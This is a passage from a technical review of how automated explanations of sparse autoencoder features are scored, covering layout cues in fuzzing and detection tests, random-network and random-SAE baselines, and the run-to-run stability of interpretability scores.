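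| Test items | Position rule | Count rule | Model scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 Small | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | 0.552 | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Delphi, default | 0.978 | 0.944 | – |
| Delphi, centred texts | 0.994 | 0.935 | – |

The Gemma row covers only 27 runs on 12 features. The position rule in the last row checks the last token. Chen chose this rule after seeing the data, so its score is biased upward. SAEBench also centres its texts, but its detection test shows them without marks, so these rules can't be applied there.

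The stored Neuronpedia runs don't record which tokens were marked, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the code, inferring which version Neuronpedia had used. If the wrong marks instead fell on random tokens, with about 3.6 marks among 17 tokens, one would land on the centre 21% of the time. The centre rule would then score 0.880, and its lead over the model scorers would no longer be statistically significant (p = 0.16). The count rule doesn't depend on where the marks fall, so its score of 0.969 is firmer evidence of a cue.

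Chen also found a leak while checking delphi. The program resets its random number generator both when it chooses texts for the explainer and when it chooses texts for the test. As a result, the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 activating test texts for every feature.

### The most that marks can reveal

There is a limit to how well any rule can do from the marks alone. Let S be whatever the rule uses, such as the number of marks or whether the centre has one. Let p₊(S) be the probability of S among activating texts, p₋(S) its probability among non-activating texts, and g(S) the probability that the rule returns "yes" given S.

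The rule's accuracy on activating texts is the sum of g(S)p₊(S) over all values of S. On non-activating texts, it is 1 minus the sum of g(S)p₋(S). Averaging the two gives the balanced accuracy:

BA = ½ (1 + Σ g(S)[p₊(S) − p₋(S)])

To make the sum as large as possible, the rule should answer "yes" wherever p₊(S) is larger than p₋(S), and "no" everywhere else. The sum then contains all the positive differences and none of the negative ones. Each set of probabilities adds up to 1, so the positive and negative differences cancel, and the positive ones add up to half the total size of all the differences. This quantity is called the total variation distance:

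TV = ½ Σ |p₊(S) − p₋(S)|

The limit is therefore

BA ≤ ½ (1 + TV)

Suppose the centre token is marked in 95% of activating texts and 5% of non-activating ones. The probability of a marked centre differs by 0.90 between the two groups, and so does the probability of an unmarked centre, so TV is ½ × (0.90 + 0.90) = 0.90. A rule that checks only whether the centre is marked can score at most 0.95. Answering "yes" whenever the centre is marked reaches this limit, because it is right on 95% of each group.

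In delphi's default texts, the 25th token is marked in 4.3% of activating texts and in every non-activating one, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.957 and the limit is 0.9785. The best rule is to answer "no" when that token is marked, and it scored 0.978.

Using more of the layout can raise the limit. If every activating text had two marks and every non-activating text had four, TV for the number of marks would be 1, and counting them would give a perfect score. If the marks followed the same distribution in both groups, TV would be 0, and every rule based on the marks would have an expected score of 0.5. The limit doesn't apply to a scorer that also reads the texts, because understanding them can improve its score.

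### Top-activating excerpts listed first

The third cue is the order of the excerpts in the data from OpenAI's 2023 project. The released files list each neuron's five top-activating excerpts before the random ones. Chen tried predicting 1 for every token in the first five excerpts and 0 for every token in the others. On 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, this rule had an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator, and it did better on 287 of the neurons.

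GPT-4 never received the order of the excerpts, so it couldn't have used this cue. Chen also thought of the rule after seeing the data. The result mainly shows how much of a simulation score can come from identifying which excerpts activate a neuron, without identifying which words do.

A pooled correlation can be split into two parts to measure this. One part comes from picking out the right tokens within each excerpt, and the other from knowing which excerpts have higher average activations. The formula is

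r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here η² is the share of the variance in the true activations that comes from differences between excerpt averages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. The correlation between true and predicted activations is r_w after subtracting each excerpt's average from its tokens, and r_b is the correlation between the excerpt averages, weighted by length. The formula holds because deviations within an excerpt sum to zero, so they can't correlate with anything that is constant across the excerpt.

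Suppose a test has two excerpts of four tokens each, and the neuron fires only once, with an activation of 8, on the second token of the first excerpt. The table shows four sets of predictions.

| Predictions, first excerpt | Predictions, second excerpt | Within | Between | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 8, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
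| 0, 8, 0, 0 | 0, 8, 0, 0 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| 0, 0, 8, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.29 | 0.14 | −0.14 |

The prediction in the second row picks out the right excerpt but no particular word, and still scores 0.38. This equals η, the highest score possible for a prediction that is constant within each excerpt. The prediction in the last row also picks out the right excerpt, but it picks the wrong word and scores below zero. A simulator that gives every token in a promising excerpt the same value can therefore outscore one that picks the wrong word.

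For the 400 neurons, η averaged 0.288. A predictor would need to know each excerpt's true average activation to get this score, so it couldn't be used in practice. But 0.288 is well above GPT-4's 0.160, so a score of 0.160 doesn't establish that a simulator can find the right tokens.

The split can also change how a comparison of two simulators looks. Chen ran the same test with Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Jev's average Pearson correlation was 0.197, 0.037 higher than GPT-4's. About 0.027 of this lead came from differences between excerpts and 0.010 from differences between tokens within them. When Chen instead scored the simulators on how well they ranked the tokens, Jev had no detectable lead.

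### Whether scorers use the cues

If a rule beats a model scorer, that doesn't show that the scorer relied on the cue the rule uses. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this for sentence pairs. They took 600 items that a classifier could label from part of the input, and edited the other part of each input by hand so that the correct label changed. A model that relied on the unedited part would keep giving the old label. A model given the whole input was right on 75% to 90% of items for seven of the eight kinds of edit, and on 42% for the other. It had learned to use the whole input in most cases, even though its training data would have let it rely on only part.

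The equivalent test for fuzzing needs items where the centre cue points to the wrong answer. Chen found only 16 such items for each of three model scorers. In 11, the feature was active but the centre was unmarked, and the scorers correctly accepted nine, nine and ten of these. All three correctly rejected the other five, which were non-activating texts with a marked centre. The scorers show no sign of following the cue, but 16 items are too few to rule it out.

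An ordinary scorer has no obvious way to learn the centre rule, because it isn't given the information that the texts were cut around the peak. The number of marks is easier to detect, because a scorer can compare several texts in one batch. Scorers did slightly better on features where the count rule did well (rank correlations of about 0.3). They may have used the count, or features that fire sharply on a few tokens may just be easier for both the scorers and the count rule.

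A scorer trained on such texts has more chance to learn their layout. Chen trained a small model on explanations and Neuronpedia snippets from 360 features, and it scored 0.526 on 100 new features. The same model trained without explanations scored 0.438. On texts without the centring, the model trained with explanations fell to 0.193. Researchers who fine-tune their own simulators should therefore also train one without explanations for comparison.

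Even if the cues raise scores, they might raise them all by a similar amount and leave the ranking of features unchanged. Chen tested this with Jev on 49 features, using Neuronpedia's centred snippets and new texts without centring. Before the analysis, he wrote down that he would count the cues as harmful if Jev's scores on the centred snippets correlated more strongly with the centre rule's scores than with Jev's own scores on the new texts. The results did not meet this criterion, as the rank correlation was 0.512 with the centre rule's scores and 0.732 with Jev's scores on the new texts.

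This result doesn't show that the rankings are safe, because the test could miss a moderate reordering. On made-up rankings, it detected harm reliably only when the cropping had more influence than the features' real scores. The correlation of 0.732 is also lower than Chen's estimates of how well each set of texts agrees with itself (0.925 and 0.888). A related test of whether the cue changes which explanation of a feature scores best was inconclusive, because ten texts per feature were too few to identify the best explanation reliably.

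Jev's average score did fall, from 0.478 on the centred snippets to 0.331 on the new texts, with a drop for 44 of the 49 features. The new texts are also longer and include a larger share of random ones, so the centring may not explain the whole drop. An explanation that scores 0.33 on the new texts could be as good as one that scores 0.48 on the centred snippets.

### Removing the cues

To remove the centre cue, Chen cut 64-token windows from ordinary web text and placed the peak at a random position in each. He used five activating and five random windows for nearly every feature. The centre rule then scored 0.003, and the best single position for all features, chosen afterwards, scored only 0.015. Joining four of Neuronpedia's snippets into a longer text didn't remove the cue, because the peaks stayed in the middle of each snippet. A rule given the start of each snippet scored 0.496 on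 these texts, slightly more than Jev's 0.476.

Building new texts can also introduce errors in the activations. When Chen first recomputed the activations without the special token that marks the beginning of a text, their median correlation with Neuronpedia's values was only 0.082. Adding the token raised it to 0.978. GPT-2 produces extremely large activations at the first position, whatever token is there, so without the special token, the first real word accounted for a median of 84% of the SAE's total activation.

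In theory, the mark cues are simple to remove. For each non-activating text, the program could copy the mark positions from a randomly chosen activating text of the same length for the same feature. The marks would then have the same distribution in both groups, TV would be 0, and no rule based only on the marks could beat chance. Chen derived this method but didn't build or test items with it.

Random windows don't remove the difference between activating and random excerpts, so Chen recommends reporting the within-excerpt part of a simulation score separately. For Jev on the new texts, that part was 0.285 of a total score of 0.331, so most of the score reflects an ability to find the right tokens.

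### Shuffled explanations

Rules that ignore the explanation show how well a scorer could do from the test's layout alone. To find out how a particular scorer does without the right explanation, researchers can rerun the test with another feature's explanation. Paulo et al. and Kopf et al. had used similar controls to check that their scores fell to about chance. Chen ran this control on the new texts with two simulators.

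| Simulator | Right explanation | Shuffled explanation | Features on which the right one scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 | 46 of 49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.019 | 41 of 49 |

Both simulators clearly used the explanations. Two open models of the same type as Jev failed a similar check on OpenAI's neurons, scoring close to zero with either explanation. Jev's developer doesn't disclose the model's design or training data. Chen presents Jev's result as proof that a scorer can pass the test, without recommending Jev over other scorers.

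A control with a shuffled explanation doesn't detect every use of a cue. Suppose a fuzzing test of the "stop" feature marks the central "stop" in texts with "don't stop" and "won't stop", and an off-centre "stop" in texts about bus stops. Given the explanation "the word stop", a scorer that reads only the explanation and the marked words would accept every item and score 0.5. A scorer that also requires the mark to be in the centre would score 1.0 with the same faulty explanation. Given a shuffled explanation about tennis, this second scorer would reject every item and score 0.5, so it would seem to pass the control. The centre rule also scores 1.0 on these items, which exposes the problem.

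Chen therefore proposes two conditions for treating a score as evidence about an explanation. The scorer must beat the best rule that ignores the explanation on the same items, and shuffling the explanations must lower its score to that rule's level or below. Neuronpedia's stored GPT-2 scores fail the first condition on average. Jev meets both on the new texts. Llama's result is less clear, because it beat every rule that uses the same position for all features, but not a rule given the best position for each feature.

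Even these conditions can miss shortcuts that depend on two parts of the input together. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, giving the hypothesis-only classifier one word from the premise raised its accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%. In a detection test, the corresponding shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever a text contains a word from the explanation. An explanation-free rule can't reveal this shortcut because it uses neither the text nor the explanation, and shuffling the explanations would lower the score just as it would without the shortcut. Hard negatives that contain the same word would expose it.

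## Comparing features, dictionaries and networks by their scores

A fair test with hard negatives shows how well one explanation works, but researchers often also use scores to rank thousands of features, then inspect or steer with the top few. Such a ranking is useful only if a second run would give much the same order. Researchers also average scores over a dictionary (the whole set of features that one SAE learns) to compare SAE designs. The average helps them choose between designs only if it depends more on the design than on the test. Some also treat a high average as evidence that an SAE has found what the network learned, but it is evidence of this only if the average is lower for a network that has learned nothing.

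### Averages over a dictionary

SAEBench, whose detection test came up earlier, combines explanation scores with other measures. Zhang and Wang count eight measures in it, covering reconstruction, concept detection, interpretability and disentanglement (whether features keep different concepts separate). According to Delisle and Tan's summary of its results, SAEs that reconstruct activations better at a given sparsity do not reliably do better on the other measures. A designer therefore can't use reconstruction as a substitute for the others.

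Variance explained can also overstate how well an SAE reconstructs activations when one direction holds most of the variance. In GPT-2's middle layer, a single direction holds about 97% of it. If an SAE reconstructs that direction perfectly but misses 14% of the remaining variance, its total error is 0.03 × 0.14, or about 0.4%, so its variance explained is 99.6%. Delisle and Tan found a more extreme case in Qwen-2.5-7B, where SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance overall but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction.

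The same direction distorts feature rankings. Delisle and Tan ranked the features of a GPT-2 SAE by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each one. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in a second SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. A researcher who explained only the top-ranked features would mostly be explaining features specific to one training run, however well the explanations scored.

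### Networks with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether explanation scores fall when the subject model has learned nothing. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions of the model at each size.

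| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Every weight, drawn with the same mean and variance as in the trained weight matrix |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Every weight except the embedding and unembedding tables |
| Step 0 | Every weight, as it was just before training began |
| Control | The token embeddings, which change every time a token occurs; the other weights are trained |

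In the control, the network receives a different list of numbers each time "stop" appears, so no feature can respond to "stop" consistently and scores should be close to chance.

Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 random features from each SAE and scored the explanations by fuzzing. In the largest model, the AUROC curves for the trained network and the three random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained one, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The small-model result agrees with Bricken and colleagues, who had found that scores distinguished trained from random single-layer networks.

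The "stop" example shows how a random network can score so well. Its weights are random but fixed, so it turns the same word into similar activations each time, and an SAE can learn a feature for that word. "The word stop" is then a correct explanation and passes any test with random negatives. A trained network may instead have a feature for "stop" after "don't" or "won't", which is harder to describe and for a scorer to apply, so the random network could even get the higher average score.

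Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. If p(t) is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t in its top examples, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(t) ln p(t)

A feature that fires only on "stop" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on four tokens has an entropy of ln 4, about 1.39. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained networks. It tended to be lower in the random networks and did not rise in the same way, so their features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The control had high entropy throughout because its features fired on tokens with nothing in common, so high entropy does not indicate quality, and the measure is informative only alongside an explanation score.

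Random activations might break up into sparse features because the text already has sparse structure. Suppose the network's input is x = Dz + noise, where z is a long list that is mostly zeros and D assigns a direction to each entry. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z + new noise. This changes the directions but not z, so an SAE may still be able to recover z. Random networks might also make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues found some evidence for this too, since ordinary word vectors became easier to represent sparsely after passing through a small random network. They leave open which effect matters more.

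These results don't show that SAEs fail on trained networks, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that they do. They cite an earlier experiment on chess models, in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Chess may differ from language because a useful concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. They also allow that a random network performs a simple computation, preserving the structure of its input, which the SAE may describe faithfully. I find this reading persuasive. The explanations of random networks were accurate, but it would be a mistake to treat their accuracy as a sign of learning. A test of effects on the output would presumably distinguish trained networks from random ones easily, because a random network produces gibberish whether or not it is steered.

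The study tested one model family and used the same model as explainer and scorer. Other studies can apply its lesson fairly easily by running the same pipeline on a randomised copy of the subject model and reporting the average score for both models.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and made part of the SAE random. Besides their test of causal editing, they compared explanation scores, reconstruction and sparse probing, which measures how well a few features predict a labelled concept such as sentiment. They built three baselines, mainly for Gemma 2 2B:

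- **Frozen decoder:** every feature's direction is random and fixed, and training adjusts only when each feature fires.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's directions are random and fixed, and training adjusts the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder's directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

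The third restriction is tighter than it may sound. A cosine of 0.8 is an angle of about 37°, and two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions are usually almost at right angles. A direction that starts at 90° to a meaningful one and turns 37° towards it is still 53° away, a cosine of 0.6.

The baselines' explanations scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for those of fully trained SAEs. The baselines explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the SAEs, and scored 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72. The explanation scores come from a single run, so the 0.03 gap between them is uncertain.

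However, random directions in a trained network can still be meaningful. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators saw patterns in the top sentences for most random directions in BERT. The baselines' unfrozen parameters are also trained, so explanations of the baselines' features may describe real structure in Gemma's activations. The comparison undermines the inference that if features are easy to explain, they are the directions the network uses.

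Korznikov and colleagues tested that step directly on artificial activations, where they knew the true features. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding an average of 20 active features out of 3,200, each with its own random direction. When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of active features per input, found 99.9% of them. Another design, BatchTopK, explained about 67% of the variance but found only three of the 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, all four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them the most common ones.

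Real features are probably not independent random directions, so these percentages may not apply to real networks, but a similar problem occurs there. Delisle and Tan cite earlier work by Paulo and Belrose, who trained SAEs on the same Llama data from different random starts and found that only about 30% of features were shared. If both dictionaries score well, we can't tell from their scores which one, if either, contains the network's own features.

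### Would a second run give the same scores?

Even a ranking within one dictionary needs scores that repeat. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) examines this for simulation, detection, fuzzing and FADE's purity, on SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a multilingual model from Switzerland. The researchers varied four choices, one at a time:

- the corpus: the Pile, C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia or GitHub code
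- the draw: five random sets of ten texts from each feature's 100 most strongly activating ones
- the explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording: the original explanation or one of three paraphrases

They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = between-feature variance / (between-feature variance + within-feature variance)

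Suppose three features, A, B and C, each get a score on two draws.

| Case | First draw: A, B, C | Second draw: A, B, C | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores repeat | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Scores reshuffle | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.6 | −0.36 |
| Scores all shift | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | −0.3, 0.0, 0.3 | 0.18 |

In the first case, the features' averages are 0.25, 0.55 and 0.85, with a variance of 0.09. The variance within each feature is 0.005, and half of it remains in the variance of the averages because each average uses two draws. The between-feature variance is therefore 0.09 − 0.0025 = 0.0875, and the ICC is 0.0875 / 0.0925, or 0.95. In the second case, each draw has the same mean as in the first, but the order of the features changes between draws. The ICC is negative because a feature's two scores are less alike than scores picked at random. In the last case, the order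 is identical on both draws, but the ICC is low because this version counts a shift in every score as disagreement.

The next table gives the study's ICCs, with Pythia first and Apertus second. The researchers treat 0.75 or more as good and below 0.5 as poor.

| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
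| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording an explanation hardly changed its simulation or detection score, and detection scores were also stable across explainers. Choosing different texts had a much larger effect. On all five draws, one Pythia feature got the explanation "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions" or something close to it. Its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Since the explanation barely changed, the test texts must have caused most of the variation in the simulation score.

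Fuzzing never got above 0.35 on this measure, even when only the wording changed. However, its average score in this study was between 0.51 and 0.57, barely better than chance, whereas Paulo and colleagues' median was 0.76. The test used here worked within activating texts, like EleutherAI's harder first version, and a test on which most explanations score near chance can't rank them reliably. The result may not apply to the easier default version.

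### Draws, designs and top-ten lists

The researchers also estimated how much each choice contributes to the variance in scores. For simulation on Pythia, they attribute 59% of the variance to the draw and less than 7% to the SAE design in their text, but 50% and 2% in their full table. Either way, the draw matters far more than the design. The shares for the four pipeline choices and the design add up to about 100%, so they leave out lasting differences between features.

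The five draws' average simulation scores on Pythia were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. With about 240 features, independent random draws should give averages within a few hundredths of each other. The draws also ranked in the same order on Apertus. Something common to all the features in a draw must have shifted their scores together, perhaps a random seed that picked the same positions from every feature's list of texts. This is the third case in the example above, and it accounts for roughly 44% of the variance in the Pythia scores. A researcher could remove such a shift by subtracting each draw's average.

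Subtracting the average would not make the rankings more consistent, because shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change which features come top. The researchers compared top-ten lists by their Jaccard index, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either, and divided this by the value expected by chance to get the "lift". With 239 features, two random lists of ten share 0.42 features on average. Between draws on Pythia, the lift for simulation was 0.8, so the lists typically shared no features or one. The lifts for purity and detection were 1.7 and 2.1. Fuzzing had the highest lift, 6.2, which still means only about two shared features out of ten. When only the wording changed, the top-ten lists for detection typically shared nine features.

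Average scores over a dictionary are steadier than scores for single features, because errors in single features partly cancel out. Average detection scores on Pythia ranged from 0.611 to 0.629 across draws, from 0.655 to 0.688 across corpora, and from 0.657 to 0.678 across three SAE designs. The gap between designs (0.021) is about the same as the gap between draws (0.018) and smaller than the gap between corpora (0.033). Two papers that used different corpora could easily rank the designs in opposite orders. A gap of 0.021 might still be real if one study tests every design on the same corpus with several draws.

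Some disagreement between corpora may also be real. One Pythia feature got an explanation about bacterial species on the Pile and one about computer viruses on GitHub code, and both scored well on simulation. If the feature responds to "infection" in a broad sense, each explanation is right for its own corpus. Another feature may have a clear meaning in code and none in encyclopedia articles. Such differences are less likely to account for the poor agreement between scores on the Pile and C4, which both consist largely of general web text. The set of scored features also changed with the corpus, since 258 of the sampled Pythia features fired on the Pile texts but only 215 fired on the Wikipedia texts.

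The study was also limited to one layer per model and at most 267 features per condition. Gemini Flash was the only scorer, so the study didn't measure the effect of changing the scorer. The detection test had ten activating and ten non-activating texts, so one changed answer moves a score by 0.05, about as much as the features' scores typically differed within a draw. A longer test should be more reliable. Comparing the variance from designs with the variance from draws is also awkward, because each design has its own features and nobody can follow a single feature from one SAE to another.

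### A stability check

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* recommends checking stability before interpreting a difference in scores. With a few additions, the procedure is:

1. Fix the features, corpus, explainer and scorer. Choose one thing to vary, by default the random draw of texts, which is the cheapest.
2. Run the whole pipeline several times. The study used five draws.
3. Compute the ICC. If it is below 0.5, don't rely on differences between single features.
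4. Compute the lift for the top-ten or top-twenty list. If it is below 2, don't select features by score.
5. Compare the draws' averages. If they differ by more than chance would allow, look for a fault in the sampling code.
6. Report the corpus (name, size and type of text), the number of activating texts and how the program chose them, the number of draws, the explainer's name and version, and at least one of the two stability figures.

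The study's checklist leaves out the scorer and the choice of non-activating texts. Both can change a score substantially, so a report should include them.

None of the four scores reached an ICC of 0.5 across draws in the study, but averaging several draws can help. If one draw has reliability r, the average of m independent draws has reliability

mr / [1 + (m − 1)r]

Detection on Pythia had r = 0.18, so five draws would bring it to about 0.52, and 14 would bring it to about 0.75. When r is zero or negative, as it was for simulation, the formula predicts no improvement from more draws, and the researcher has to change the test. A score can pass the check and still be invalid, because a rule that exploits the layout of the test items could give the same wrong answer every time.

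### Removing the explanation

Paulo and Belrose's intruder test removes two of these sources of variation, the choice of explainer and the wording of the explanation, because the scorer only has to find the odd text out among five. This suits it to comparing dictionaries, since a low score can't result from a bad explanation. For example, a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" would pass if the scorer noticed what four of the texts had in common, even if no explainer had managed to describe it.

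The result still depends on the sample, the corpus and the scorer. The test also doesn't solve the problem that Heap and colleagues found. For a random network's "stop" feature, four texts have "stop" marked and one has something else marked, so the odd one out is very easy to spot. The test measures whether a feature's activating texts have something visible in common, which is a reasonable definition of interpretability but doesn't show how the feature arose. The test produces no label either, so anyone who wants to search or steer by description still has to write explanations and test them.

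### Which features count most

An average over a dictionary usually gives every feature the same weight, although some are far more active than others. Zhang and Wang argue that this hides polysemantic features where they do the most harm. In their view, the purpose of an SAE is to supply "atomic interpretable units", the basic parts for explaining what a network did. Ideally, features and concepts match one to one. From this they derive five requirements: no duplicate features, no missing concepts, one concept per feature, no unused features, and few active features on any input. Explanation scores mainly test whether each feature has a single concept.

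They define a feature's dominance on an input as its share of the total activation:

dominance of feature i = |fᵢ| / Σ|fⱼ|

Suppose a quarter of the features carry 80% of the activation and their explanations score 0.5, while explanations of the rest score 0.8. The plain average is 0.725. The average weighted by each feature's share of the activation is 0.56, which better describes the explanation quality someone would find when tracing the network's behaviour on a typical text.

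Zhang and Wang's test, DAME, divides features into four groups by average dominance and scores each group separately. For each question, the scorer reads the explanation and three texts, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the feature's activation range, and ranks the texts by activation. Only a fully correct order counts, so guessing succeeds one time in six. Unlike detection, the test depends on how strongly a feature fires. In a check with 80 artificial features, Zhang and Wang swapped the descriptions of high and middle activation. DAME scored the correct explanation higher than the swapped one for all 80 features, while yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22.

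Across more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8% on average and the others 64.1%. The gap was small but fairly consistent, appearing in 65% of the SAEs. It was largest for BatchTopK, at 5.9 points, and absent for two of the seven designs. It persisted when Zhang and Wang compared features that fired equally often, and when they swapped explainers and judges on six of the SAEs. Dominant features could still score lower because each represents a single concept that is harder to put into words. But in SAEs trained on artificial data, dominant features were also less specific to one known concept, as measured without a language model as judge.

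Dominant features were also more often redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two features as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and features in the most dominant quarter typically had 1.64 times the average number of redundant partners. In one SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They share only seven of their 366 firing positions, but writing either feature's decoder direction into the network raised the score of the same next token, "aim", by a similar amount.

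Both features could have accurate input-side explanations with high scores, and an average would count them as two successes. Someone tracing why the model wrote "aim" might attribute the word to the article in one sentence and the possessive in another, and miss that both features push the output in nearly the same direction. Zhang and Wang therefore recommend checking both the explanation scores and the similarity of the dominant features' decoder directions before using an SAE to trace or change a model's behaviour.
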